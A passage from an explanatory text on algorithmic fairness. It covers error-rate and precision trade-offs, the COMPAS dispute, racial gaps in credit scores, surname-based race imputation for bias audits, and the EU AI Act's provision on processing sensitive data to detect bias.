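For three of the four groups, the false positive rate and precision suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model was biased against them. People with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation, but investigations of this group also found mistakes more often. The case against the model is strongest for women, because it flagged them more often than men and with lower precision, even though they made no more mistakes in the random sample. The label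 was also crude because it did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

The Swedish welfare agency replied that wrongful selection was not a disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision, but being investigated is itself a burden. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency stopped using the model during a 2025 inspection by the data protection authority and said it wanted to check whether the model complied with EU AI rules. Computer Weekly also reports that a February 2024 British government assessment of a model that vets benefit payments found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analyzed, including age, disability and nationality. Amsterdam scrapped its own welfare-fraud model after a live pilot still showed bias against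 women, according to a project description published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### How one standard can produce unequal error rates

An agency might defend a gap in error rates by saying that it applied one standard to everyone and that the groups differed in risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a general version of this argument. Error rates depend on the cutoff, but also on the risk distribution, which is the number of people in a group at each level of risk. In the hiring example, the equivalent is the number of applicants with each score. The score in the calibration table gives very different error rates as the cutoff moves:

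| Scores selected | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 75% and 56% | 12.5% and 4% | 90% and 90% |
| 3 and 4 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 86% and 73% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 100% and 100% | 65% and 40% | 70% and 62.5% |

The model satisfies equalized odds at only one of the three cutoffs, even though the company always applies the same cutoff to both groups and each score means the same thing in both. If the company selects only applicants with a 4, qualified people in B are less likely to be selected than qualified people in A because a smaller share of them have a 4. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a company holds two groups to the same standard depends on people at the margin, close to the cutoff, but error rates also include people far from it.

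Equalizing error rates can therefore require different cutoffs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that a court in Broward County detains defendants with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. To equalize false positive rates, the court would need to lower the cutoff to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. It would then detain some white defendants who posed less risk than Black defendants it released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, since people who commit violence mostly hurt members of their own community.

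A group's false positive rate can also fall without the model treating its members any better. If 240 clearly unqualified applicants joined group B and the model rejected them all, B's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but nobody else's chances would change. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel equalized false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate. The AUC of those predictions fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This weakens the argument that pressure to equalize error rates leads developers to collect better data.

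The objection depends on the risk estimates being accurate and on errors harming everyone about equally. The hospital in the Obermeyer study used a single cutoff on predicted cost and still passed over sicker Black patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased labels can distort risk scores and that different cutoffs are sometimes appropriate.

An assessor can partly avoid infra-marginality by looking at people close to the cutoff, as *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) proposes. In the hiring example, these are the selected applicants with a 3. In each group, half of them are qualified, so the lower precision for B does not mean the company set a lower bar for B. This check needs no outcomes for rejected applicants, but there may be too few people near the cutoff for a reliable comparison.

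Pfohl and colleagues instead adjust for differences between the groups by weighting the whole population so that its recorded characteristics match those of one group. They then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group. In American census data, recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap between racial groups when a model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrollment in public health insurance. The method is not sufficient on its own, because a poor model may pass as easily as a good one and the assessor needs some idea of what causes the outcome to choose the right characteristics.

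*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a certain margin, a more accurate classifier comes closer to holding everyone to one standard. Some error gaps come from poor information that a developer could improve. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a widely used American credit score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their machine learning model predicted default more accurately for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which improved these groups' standing.

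### Error gaps in American credit scores

Credit scores show how much the choice of measure matters in a system that lenders already use. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They studied VantageScore 4.0, which predicts whether borrowers will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, these shares fell that far behind within four years:

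| Group | Share who fell behind |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 54% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 43% |

Black borrowers and people from poor families default more often than others with the same credit score, so the score is not calibrated, and the error favors them. But among people who did not fall behind in the next four years, Black people had scores 71 points lower on average than White people. Even among people with no late payments from 1997 to 2020, the gap in 2012 scores was 13 points. A lender that relies on the score underestimates the risk of lending to Black borrowers as a group, while Black borrowers who would repay have a harder time getting credit.

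Bakker and colleagues got similar results with other ways of calculating scores from the same files, so the cause is probably the information in the files rather than VantageScore's formula. VantageScore has reported finding no statistical bias in its model, but Horwich notes in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (2026) that the company used ZIP codes to estimate ethnicity. Bakker and colleagues found that estimating ethnicity this way makes racial gaps in credit scores look smaller than they are.

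The result also depends on which borrowers are studied. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Blattner and Nelson that found no such miscalibration among people who only just qualified for a home loan. They suggest that mortgage lenders may use information beyond the score to decide whom to approve. If so, approved borrowers differ from rejected applicants with the same score, and a test on mortgages alone would miss the miscalibration that Bakker and colleagues found in the wider population.

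## Why can a model not satisfy every fairness measure?

The hiring model has equal error rates, but its selection rates and precision differ between groups A and B. No useful model could equalize all three, because 60% of group A is qualified but only 40% of group B is. Researchers studying educational and employment tests proved similar results in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The question arose again in 2016, when reporters and a software company drew opposite conclusions about COMPAS from similar data.

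### The equation behind the conflict

The proof by Chouldechova rests on an equation that anyone can derive by counting. Take a group of N people, a share p of whom are qualified. The model selects TPR × p × N qualified people, where TPR is the true positive rate. Precision then determines how many unqualified people come with them. In group A, precision is 6/7, so the model selects one unqualified person for every six qualified ones. In general, it selects (1 − precision) ÷ precision unqualified people for each qualified one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

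FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × TPR

For group A this is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.20.

The term p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is qualified, and changing the model cannot alter it. If the model had the same precision and the same true positive rate in both groups, A's false positive rate would have to be 1.5 ÷ 0.667 = 2.25 times B's. When base rates differ, at least one of the three rates must therefore differ between the groups. The exception is a model that never selects an unqualified person, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

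Selection rates conflict with error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is

gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

In the hiring example, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap of 12 percentage points. The company could close this gap while keeping error rates equal only if the model selected unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends comparing base rates before relying on equal selection rates.

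### Three cutoffs for group B

Suppose the company keeps its decisions about A and moves only the cutoff for B. To equalize selection rates, it must select another 48 people from B. Suppose 16 of them are qualified. To equalize precision, it must instead be stricter, selecting the 100 applicants from B who scored 4 and only 12 of those who scored 3.

| What is equal | Selected from B | Qualified among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Impact ratio |
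|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 176 | 128 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.786 |
| Selection rates | 224 | 144 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 112 | 96 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| *Group A, for comparison* | *560* | *480* | *0.80* | *0.20* | *0.86* | |

With equal selection rates, the company selects 16 more qualified people from B, but also 32 more unqualified ones. With equal precision, it avoids those mistakes but rejects 32 qualified people it would have selected under equal error rates. Whether the law lets an employer use different cutoffs for different groups is a separate question.

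### The same conflict in scores

A recruiter may see a score instead of a decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that estimate each person's chance of having the predicted property, and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 40%, for example, 40% are qualified.
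- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let s be the average score of qualified people and u the average score of unqualified people. Then p = p × s + (1 − p) × u, which rearranges to

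p ÷ (1 − p) = u ÷ (1 − s)

If s and u are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is also the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a score with s = 1 and u = 0, which gives every qualified person 100% and every unqualified person 0%.

The hiring model's scores are calibrated. If we use the percentages in its calibration table (90%, 50%, 40% and 0%) as scores, qualified people average 78% in group A and 70.5% in group B, while unqualified people average 33% and 20%. Group A's average is higher in both cases, even though the two groups have equal error rates at the company's cutoff.

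Even when base rates are equal, a score that meets all three conditions may be useless. Giving everyone the base rate as a score meets them, but doesn't help a recruiter identify who is qualified. The theorem also applies to scores given by human judges. It holds approximately too, so a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

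Later results are broader. Matsui Smola and Smola consider equal selection rates at every cutoff, equal error rates at every cutoff, and a requirement that each score mean the same in both groups. They prove that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can meet any two of them. For yes-or-no decisions, they also give a limit on how close a model can come to equal selection rates and equal error rates together:

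gap in selection rates + largest gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

The limit holds with either group's rates on the right-hand side. With A's rates, the limit is 12 percentage points, and the hiring model's sum already equals it. If the company keeps its decisions about A, it therefore cannot reduce the sum by changing its decisions about B.

Their main theorem is that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. If the groups' data differ in any way, even if their base rates are equal, a model can pass every test on the list and fail one that isn't on it. Passing five tests is therefore not enough to call a model fair. But the theorem counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible unfairness, including differences that harm nobody, so it gives little reason to think that every model wrongs someone.

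The conflict is slightly weaker with more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues show that equal selection rates and equal error rates can then coexist under narrow conditions. Suppose applicants are unqualified, qualified or outstanding, half of each group is unqualified, and the groups differ only in how the other half divides between qualified and outstanding. A model that only separates unqualified applicants from the rest can satisfy both measures.

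### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. The comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
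| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labeled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher-risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that precision was similar for both groups and called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the judges who use the tool, and that the errors matter to the defendants who suffer them. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

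Both sides had computed their figures correctly, and Chouldechova's equation shows how the figures are related. If precision and true positive rates had been equal for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants lowered the ratio a little.

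Northpointe was therefore right that some gap was unavoidable at equal precision, but the gap could have taken a different form. According to Chouldechova, a developer can keep precision equal and equalize either false positive rates or false negative rates, or give up equal precision and equalize both. In Broward County, equalizing false positive rates at equal precision would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%, making the tool much less useful. Giving up equal precision was more practical. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose to 69% for Black defendants. County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

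If a court gave 12 months in jail to everyone labeled higher risk and no jail time to anyone else, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve an average of 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) ≈ 2.6 months more than white defendants who were not rearrested. Differences in criminal records do not fully explain this gap in error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

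ProPublica's data also contained an error that many later studies repeated. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had kept 998 people scored after 1 April 2014 who had reoffended, but dropped those who had not, because it could not follow them for two years. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. False positive rates stay the same, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and false negative rates barely change. Precision must therefore fall, and the equation implies a drop from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together. Correcting the error weakens the case that COMPAS was accurate but leaves ProPublica's main finding in place.

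The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) argued that the central question in the disagreement was ethical, and no further analysis of the Broward data could have settled it.

### How close is close enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, which few regulators or companies demand. Some measures can also be satisfied together. For example, the hiring model has equal error rates and also equal accuracy, since it is correct for 80% of the people in each group.

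In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked how often a model could have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision between groups. They divided the possible rates into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that met all three conditions, across a wide range of base rates. When the measures had to be exactly equal, 3,640 combinations qualified, all with equal base rates. When each measure could differ by up to 10 percentage points, 199,314 qualified.

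They then tested five real datasets covering school exams, student performance, loans, diabetes and American census records. In all but 3 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected characteristic, they found a selection of some size that met the conditions without any loss of precision. Large gaps in base rates were easier to handle when the rates were near 50%. For example, such selections could include anywhere from 5% to 55% of people despite a 21-point gap between racial groups in a census question about travel time, but none existed for a German exam with an 18-point gap between rural and urban students and an overall base rate of 11%.

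These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a developer can find them. The search used the true outcomes, which no employer has when it makes a decision. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

A tolerance of 5 points would not be enough in the hiring example if the company kept its decisions about A. Even a better model that found 85% of B's qualified applicants, with a false positive rate of 15%, would have a precision of 79% for B, 7 points below A's. A tolerance of 10 points would be enough, because the company could select 144 people from B, 112 of them qualified, for a true positive rate of 70%, a false positive rate of 13% and a precision of 78%. But 16 qualified people from B would lose their place, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.64. Approximate fairness by these three measures can therefore make a fourth much worse, and the choice of tolerance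 affects how many qualified people lose their place. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with the people concerned.

### Are these measures conditions of fairness at all?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of the measures have nothing to do with fairness. If he is right, it matters little that a model can't satisfy them all at once. He imagined people who each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair because it treats everyone alike and has the best possible information.

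Suppose we divide the people between two rooms. One room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance. The other has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |

The predictor fails equalized odds and predictive parity even though the base rates are equal. With other mixtures of coins, it also fails demographic parity. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only usual criterion that the example does not rule out.

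Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the example does not apply to most predictions about people. An applicant's score describes how other people with similar records turned out, whereas a coin's label describes the coin itself. A qualified applicant can therefore lose a job because of what others did. They argue that such predictions may have to meet conditions that predictions about the coins do not.

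Hedden's example shows convincingly that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. But it gives an assessor little reason to stop measuring error rates, because nobody has true labels for applicants. A gap in error rates might come from the mix of people in each group, as it does with the coins, or from poor information about one group. Calibration would not show which, as we saw with the bank that looks only at postcodes.

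### Where the base rates come from

The theorems take base rates as given, but measured base rates can be wrong. COMPAS was meant to predict reoffending, but the data record arrests. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending probably did. Black and white defendants could have reoffended at the same rate and still had recorded rates of 51% and 39% if white people who reoffended were about 77% as likely to be arrested as Black people who did. No one can tell from the Broward data whether this happened. If it did, the true base rates are equal and the theorems don't rule out having both equal error rates and equal precision, although the published figures for both would be wrong.

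Base rates can also be accurate and still result from injustice. If group B went to worse schools, a smaller share of its members may be qualified. The equation holds whatever the cause, but the cause affects who should bear the burden of the conflict between fairness measures. It also gives a reason to spend money on training for applicants as well as on the model.

Better representation in the training data does not remove the conflict. Even if a dataset matches the applicant population exactly, or includes equal numbers from A and B, 60% of A and 40% of B will still be qualified. More data may make the model more accurate, which shrinks some gaps, but it does not change the odds in the equation.

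Forcing the base rates in a dataset to match does not help either. If the company deleted 133 of the 240 unqualified people in B from its test data, 60% of the remaining people in B would be qualified. The original model would then have equal selection rates, error rates and precision on the test, although nothing would have changed for real applicants. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that resampling hiring data to equalize base rates appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

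### Choosing by the purpose of the decision

Many researchers conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what the decision is for. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that an employer might prioritize equal selection rates, and a criminal court equal error rates. Grazioso and colleagues point out that doctors have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women if a disease is more common in one sex. The same risk score can also serve two purposes. A false positive harms the defendant when a court uses the score to choose longer sentences, while a false negative leaves someone without needed help when a probation service uses it to offer support.

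A system's purpose rules out some fairness measures but often leaves more than one. Bail decisions, for example, serve both the judge, who needs a score that means the same for every defendant, and the defendant who would not reoffend, who has an interest in not being flagged more often because of other people's arrests. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem cannot resolve such conflicts, and they decline to recommend a way to do so.

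The hiring company's choice of measure depends largely on whether it trusts its labels. If it has good evidence of who can do the job, equal true positive rates protect qualified applicants in both groups. If the labels are past managers' opinions, a model with equal error rates may only reproduce those opinions, and comparing selection rates is a better check. The company should choose a measure before it sees the results, because it could otherwise move B's cutoff to pass any one of the three tests in the table and report only that one.

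## What if nobody recorded people's race or sex?

To compare groups, an assessor needs to know who belongs to which, but often nobody has asked. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about their race, national origin or sex. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) lists home mortgages among the few exceptions. Most US states don't record race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). Even when asked, many people decline to answer, as most of the pymetrics applicants did.

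Lenders still have to avoid discrimination, so regulators estimate the missing data from proxies. The CFPB estimated sex from first names, using government records of baby names. Race is harder to estimate, and the standard method combines surname and address.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). An analyst first looks up the surname in a census table that gives the racial make-up of everyone with that name. The analyst then finds the small census area that contains the address and calculates what share of each racial group's national population lives there. In the notation of *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r who live in area g. Bayes' rule combines them:

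P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Take someone called Smith. In the 2000 census, 73% of people with this surname were White. Suppose that 22% are Black and 5% belong to other groups, and that this Smith lives in an area with 200 White adults, 700 Black adults and 100 others. With rounded national populations, the calculation is:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in the area | Product | Probability |
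|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.73 | 200 of 150 million (1.33 per million) | 0.97 | 16% |
| Black | 0.22 | 700 of 30 million (23.3 per million) | 5.13 | 83% |
| Other | 0.05 | 100 of 60 million (1.67 per million) | 0.08 | 1% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is White, but adding the address makes another group more likely. The formula uses the share of each group that lives in the area. Using the area's racial make-up instead would count group size twice, because the surname table already reflects how large each group is nationally.

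BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. For instance, people with Vietnamese surnames may live in different places from people with Indian surnames, although the census table counts both as Asian. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman, who used voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

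### How accurate the estimates are

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicants' race. The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but only 0.68 for Native American and multiracial applicants. The CFPB had dropped 12% of the original sample, nearly all because the surname was missing from the census table, which lists only surnames that at least 100 people have.

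A high AUC is compatible with many wrong guesses about individuals. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared estimates with self-reported race for more than 38 million voters in six Southern states. The method was a version of BISG that also uses first names. These are the shares of each group for whom the likeliest race was the right one:

| | Women | Men |
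|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Part of the gap between women and men arises because some women change their surnames when they marry. The method tends to classify an Asian woman as White if she has taken a White husband's surname. In North Carolina, where old voter files show earlier surnames, Dasanaike looked at women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. The method correctly classified only 13.5% of the Asian women and 10.9% of the Hispanic women. With their earlier surnames, the figures rose to 40.1% and 50.6%. An audit that uses this method to check combinations of race and sex is therefore least reliable for some of the groups where checking matters most.

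Other refinements deal with gaps in the name tables. One predicts the racial make-up of rare surnames from similar names. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) do without the tables. They ask a language model to list typical names for each group, then they sort similar names into clusters and check where each cluster is common. They estimate how common a cluster is within a group from how its frequency varies with the group's share of the local population. The method performed about as well as BISG on American voter files, and it also worked for religious sects in Lebanon, where no such tables exist.

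### Likeliest group or weighted average?

Assessors commonly use the probabilities to estimate a disparity in one of two ways. The first is to assign each person to their most likely group and calculate selection rates as usual. The second is to use the probabilities as weights, so that a selected applicant with an 83% chance of being Black and a 16% chance of being White adds 0.83 to the number of Black people selected and 0.16 to the number of White people selected.

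Suppose the company in the hiring example never recorded who belonged to group A or B, but can use surnames and addresses to sort applicants into two pools:

| | From A | From B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 960 | 40 | 555 |
| Second pool | 40 | 360 | 181 |

The company knows that 4% of the first pool and 90% of the second belong to B, but not which people. If it assigns each person to their most likely group, it gets 94% right. The estimated selection rates are then 55.5% for A and 45.3% for B, so the impact ratio is 0.82. The true ratio is 0.79, so a fairly accurate proxy makes a model that fails the four-fifths rule appear to pass it. Weighting does worse here, with a ratio of 0.84.

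Chasalow and colleagues prove that assigning people to their most likely group makes a gap like this one look smaller whenever the proxy is unrelated to the outcome within each group. Wrong assignments mix the groups, so their rates look more alike. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on estimating race for fair lending, warns that the same can happen in a regression even when overall accuracy is high.

However, the proxy is often related to the outcome, and then the error can go the other way. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine a lender that serves two neighborhoods. The rich one has 70 people from A and 30 from B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An assessor who assigns people to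 their likeliest group treats the whole rich neighborhood as A and the whole poor one as B, and finds a gap of 100 points, while weighting gives the correct 40.

The table adds their second example, in which the lender favors B within each neighborhood, and a third in which only group membership matters.

| Approval rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in the rich area, 0% in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
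| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 60% of A and 40% of B in both areas | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

The error from weighting is easier to understand because it has only one source. Chen and colleagues show that for each group

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance) ÷ (group's share of applicants)

where the covariance measures how strongly membership of the group goes with approval among people who have the same proxy values. In the third row it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 for group A in each neighborhood. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so weighting puts A's rate 8.4 points too low and B's 8.4 points too high, and most of the gap disappears. If neighbors from different groups have equal approval rates, the covariance is zero and weighting is accurate. If the favored group also does better among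 neighbors, weighting understates the gap.

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only the neighborhood as a proxy. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The overstatement grew when the researchers required more certainty before assigning anyone, and a 90% threshold left 63% of applicants unassigned. BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against an auto lender, and critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities.

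Weighting is clearly better for simply counting people. In the CFPB's mortgage data, counting only applicants with at least an 80% chance of being Hispanic gave a total 25% too low, while adding up the probabilities gave a total 4% too high.

The choice of method for estimating disparities depends on which method's assumption is more believable. Weighting is accurate for a model's decisions if the proxy includes all the model's inputs, because people with the same inputs get the same decision. But building such a proxy requires data that link race to those inputs. A newer method, BIRDiE, instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. That is more plausible for a hiring model that never sees names. It can still fail, since women who take the surname of a husband of another race may differ from other women of their own race. Dasanaike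 found that BIRDiE's estimate of the gap in party support between Asian men and women was nearly double the actual gap.

### Bounds

An assessor who trusts neither assumption can calculate the smallest and largest disparities consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) develops this approach for several measures, including gaps in true positive rates.

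In the hiring example, the first pool has 40 people from B, and anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 555 selected. In the second pool, at most 40 of the 181 people selected can be from A, so at least 141 are from B. The model therefore selected between 141 and 221 people from B. B's impact ratio is 0.59 if the model selected 141, but if it selected 221, the model slightly favors B and A's ratio is 0.93.

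These bounds are wide even though the proxy is right 94% of the time. They are too wide to determine whether this model has a disparate impact, and any precise figure for that impact depends on assumptions. A proxy that separates the groups better would narrow the bounds.

### Other ways to get the data

The simplest alternative is to ask people their race. Chen and colleagues note that American lenders may invite applicants to state it, if applicants understand that the answer is only for checking compliance and won't affect the decision. People's own answers are generally more accurate than an algorithm's guesses. But as in the pymetrics study, those who answer may not be typical, so an assessor should at least compare their selection rate with that of people who don't answer.

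A company can also have a trusted third party hold the answers, match them to the company's decisions and return only totals. With encryption, the totals can be calculated without anyone seeing an individual's answer. Suppose an applicant's phone records membership of group B as 1 and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 734 and −733. For someone in group A, the two numbers add up to 0. The company gets one number and an auditor gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for the applicants the model selected, and the sum of the two totals is the number of selected applicants from B. This protects applicants only if the company and the auditor don't pool their lists, and very small totals can still reveal someone's group. Chen and colleagues cited a lack of secure protocols as a reason assessors had to rely on proxies.

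Governments sometimes already have the data. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, knew where the students and their parents were born. In May 2024 it supplied group totals covering more than 300,000 students, leaving out any group of ten people or fewer. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a nonprofit, used the totals to compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin. In 2014, the first group was:

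- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk label
- 6.2 times as likely to be picked by staff for a home visit
- 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

The profile used only age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, but the last two were proxies for migration background. The totals covered each step, so Algorithm Audit could also show that staff added to the disparity after the algorithm scored the students. It could not tell whether the groups misused the grant at different rates, because the random sample of checks was too small.

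Few private companies can ask a statistics office for such totals. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a tool that needs no group data. It searches for clusters of people with similar records whom the algorithm treats unusually. The tool can direct an assessor to a problem, but somebody still has to find out who is in the cluster.

### The EU's exception for sensitive data

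The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to some kinds of data, including racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, as Grazioso and colleagues point out. A European employer can therefore check its model for sex bias under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs a special legal basis to check for racial bias.

The AI Act originally provided one in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed. The European Union's 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put a broader Article 4a in its place. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may still process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and they must meet six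 conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
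- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a extends the permission, on the same conditions, to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use it for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias. According to a recital, providers of high-risk systems should already be able to use the permission while they prepare for the obligations that start in December 2027.

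Some of the conditions could hinder good audits. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, makes it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, although an auditor could still receive totals. The duty to delete the data makes it harder to check a year later whether a disparity has returned.

### The privacy dispute

The European Commission had proposed letting providers and users of all AI systems process sensitive data for this purpose, with safeguards, according to a Council of the EU document. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities called for tighter limits. They said such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly defined in scope, according to the National Law Review. They also wanted to restrict it to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious, as Mondaq reports. The final text requires strict necessity and describes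 the relevant harms, but sets no separate threshold for how serious the risk must be.

The worry about misuse is reasonable, because a file that lists applicants by ethnicity or disability can leak, and a company could use it to discriminate. Estimating people's race instead of asking for it doesn't remove this risk, since a list of guesses can also be used to target people. Many people would also find it offensive for a company to guess their race from their surname, especially if it guessed wrong, and they may never learn of the mistake. Someone with parents of different races may fit none of the available categories.

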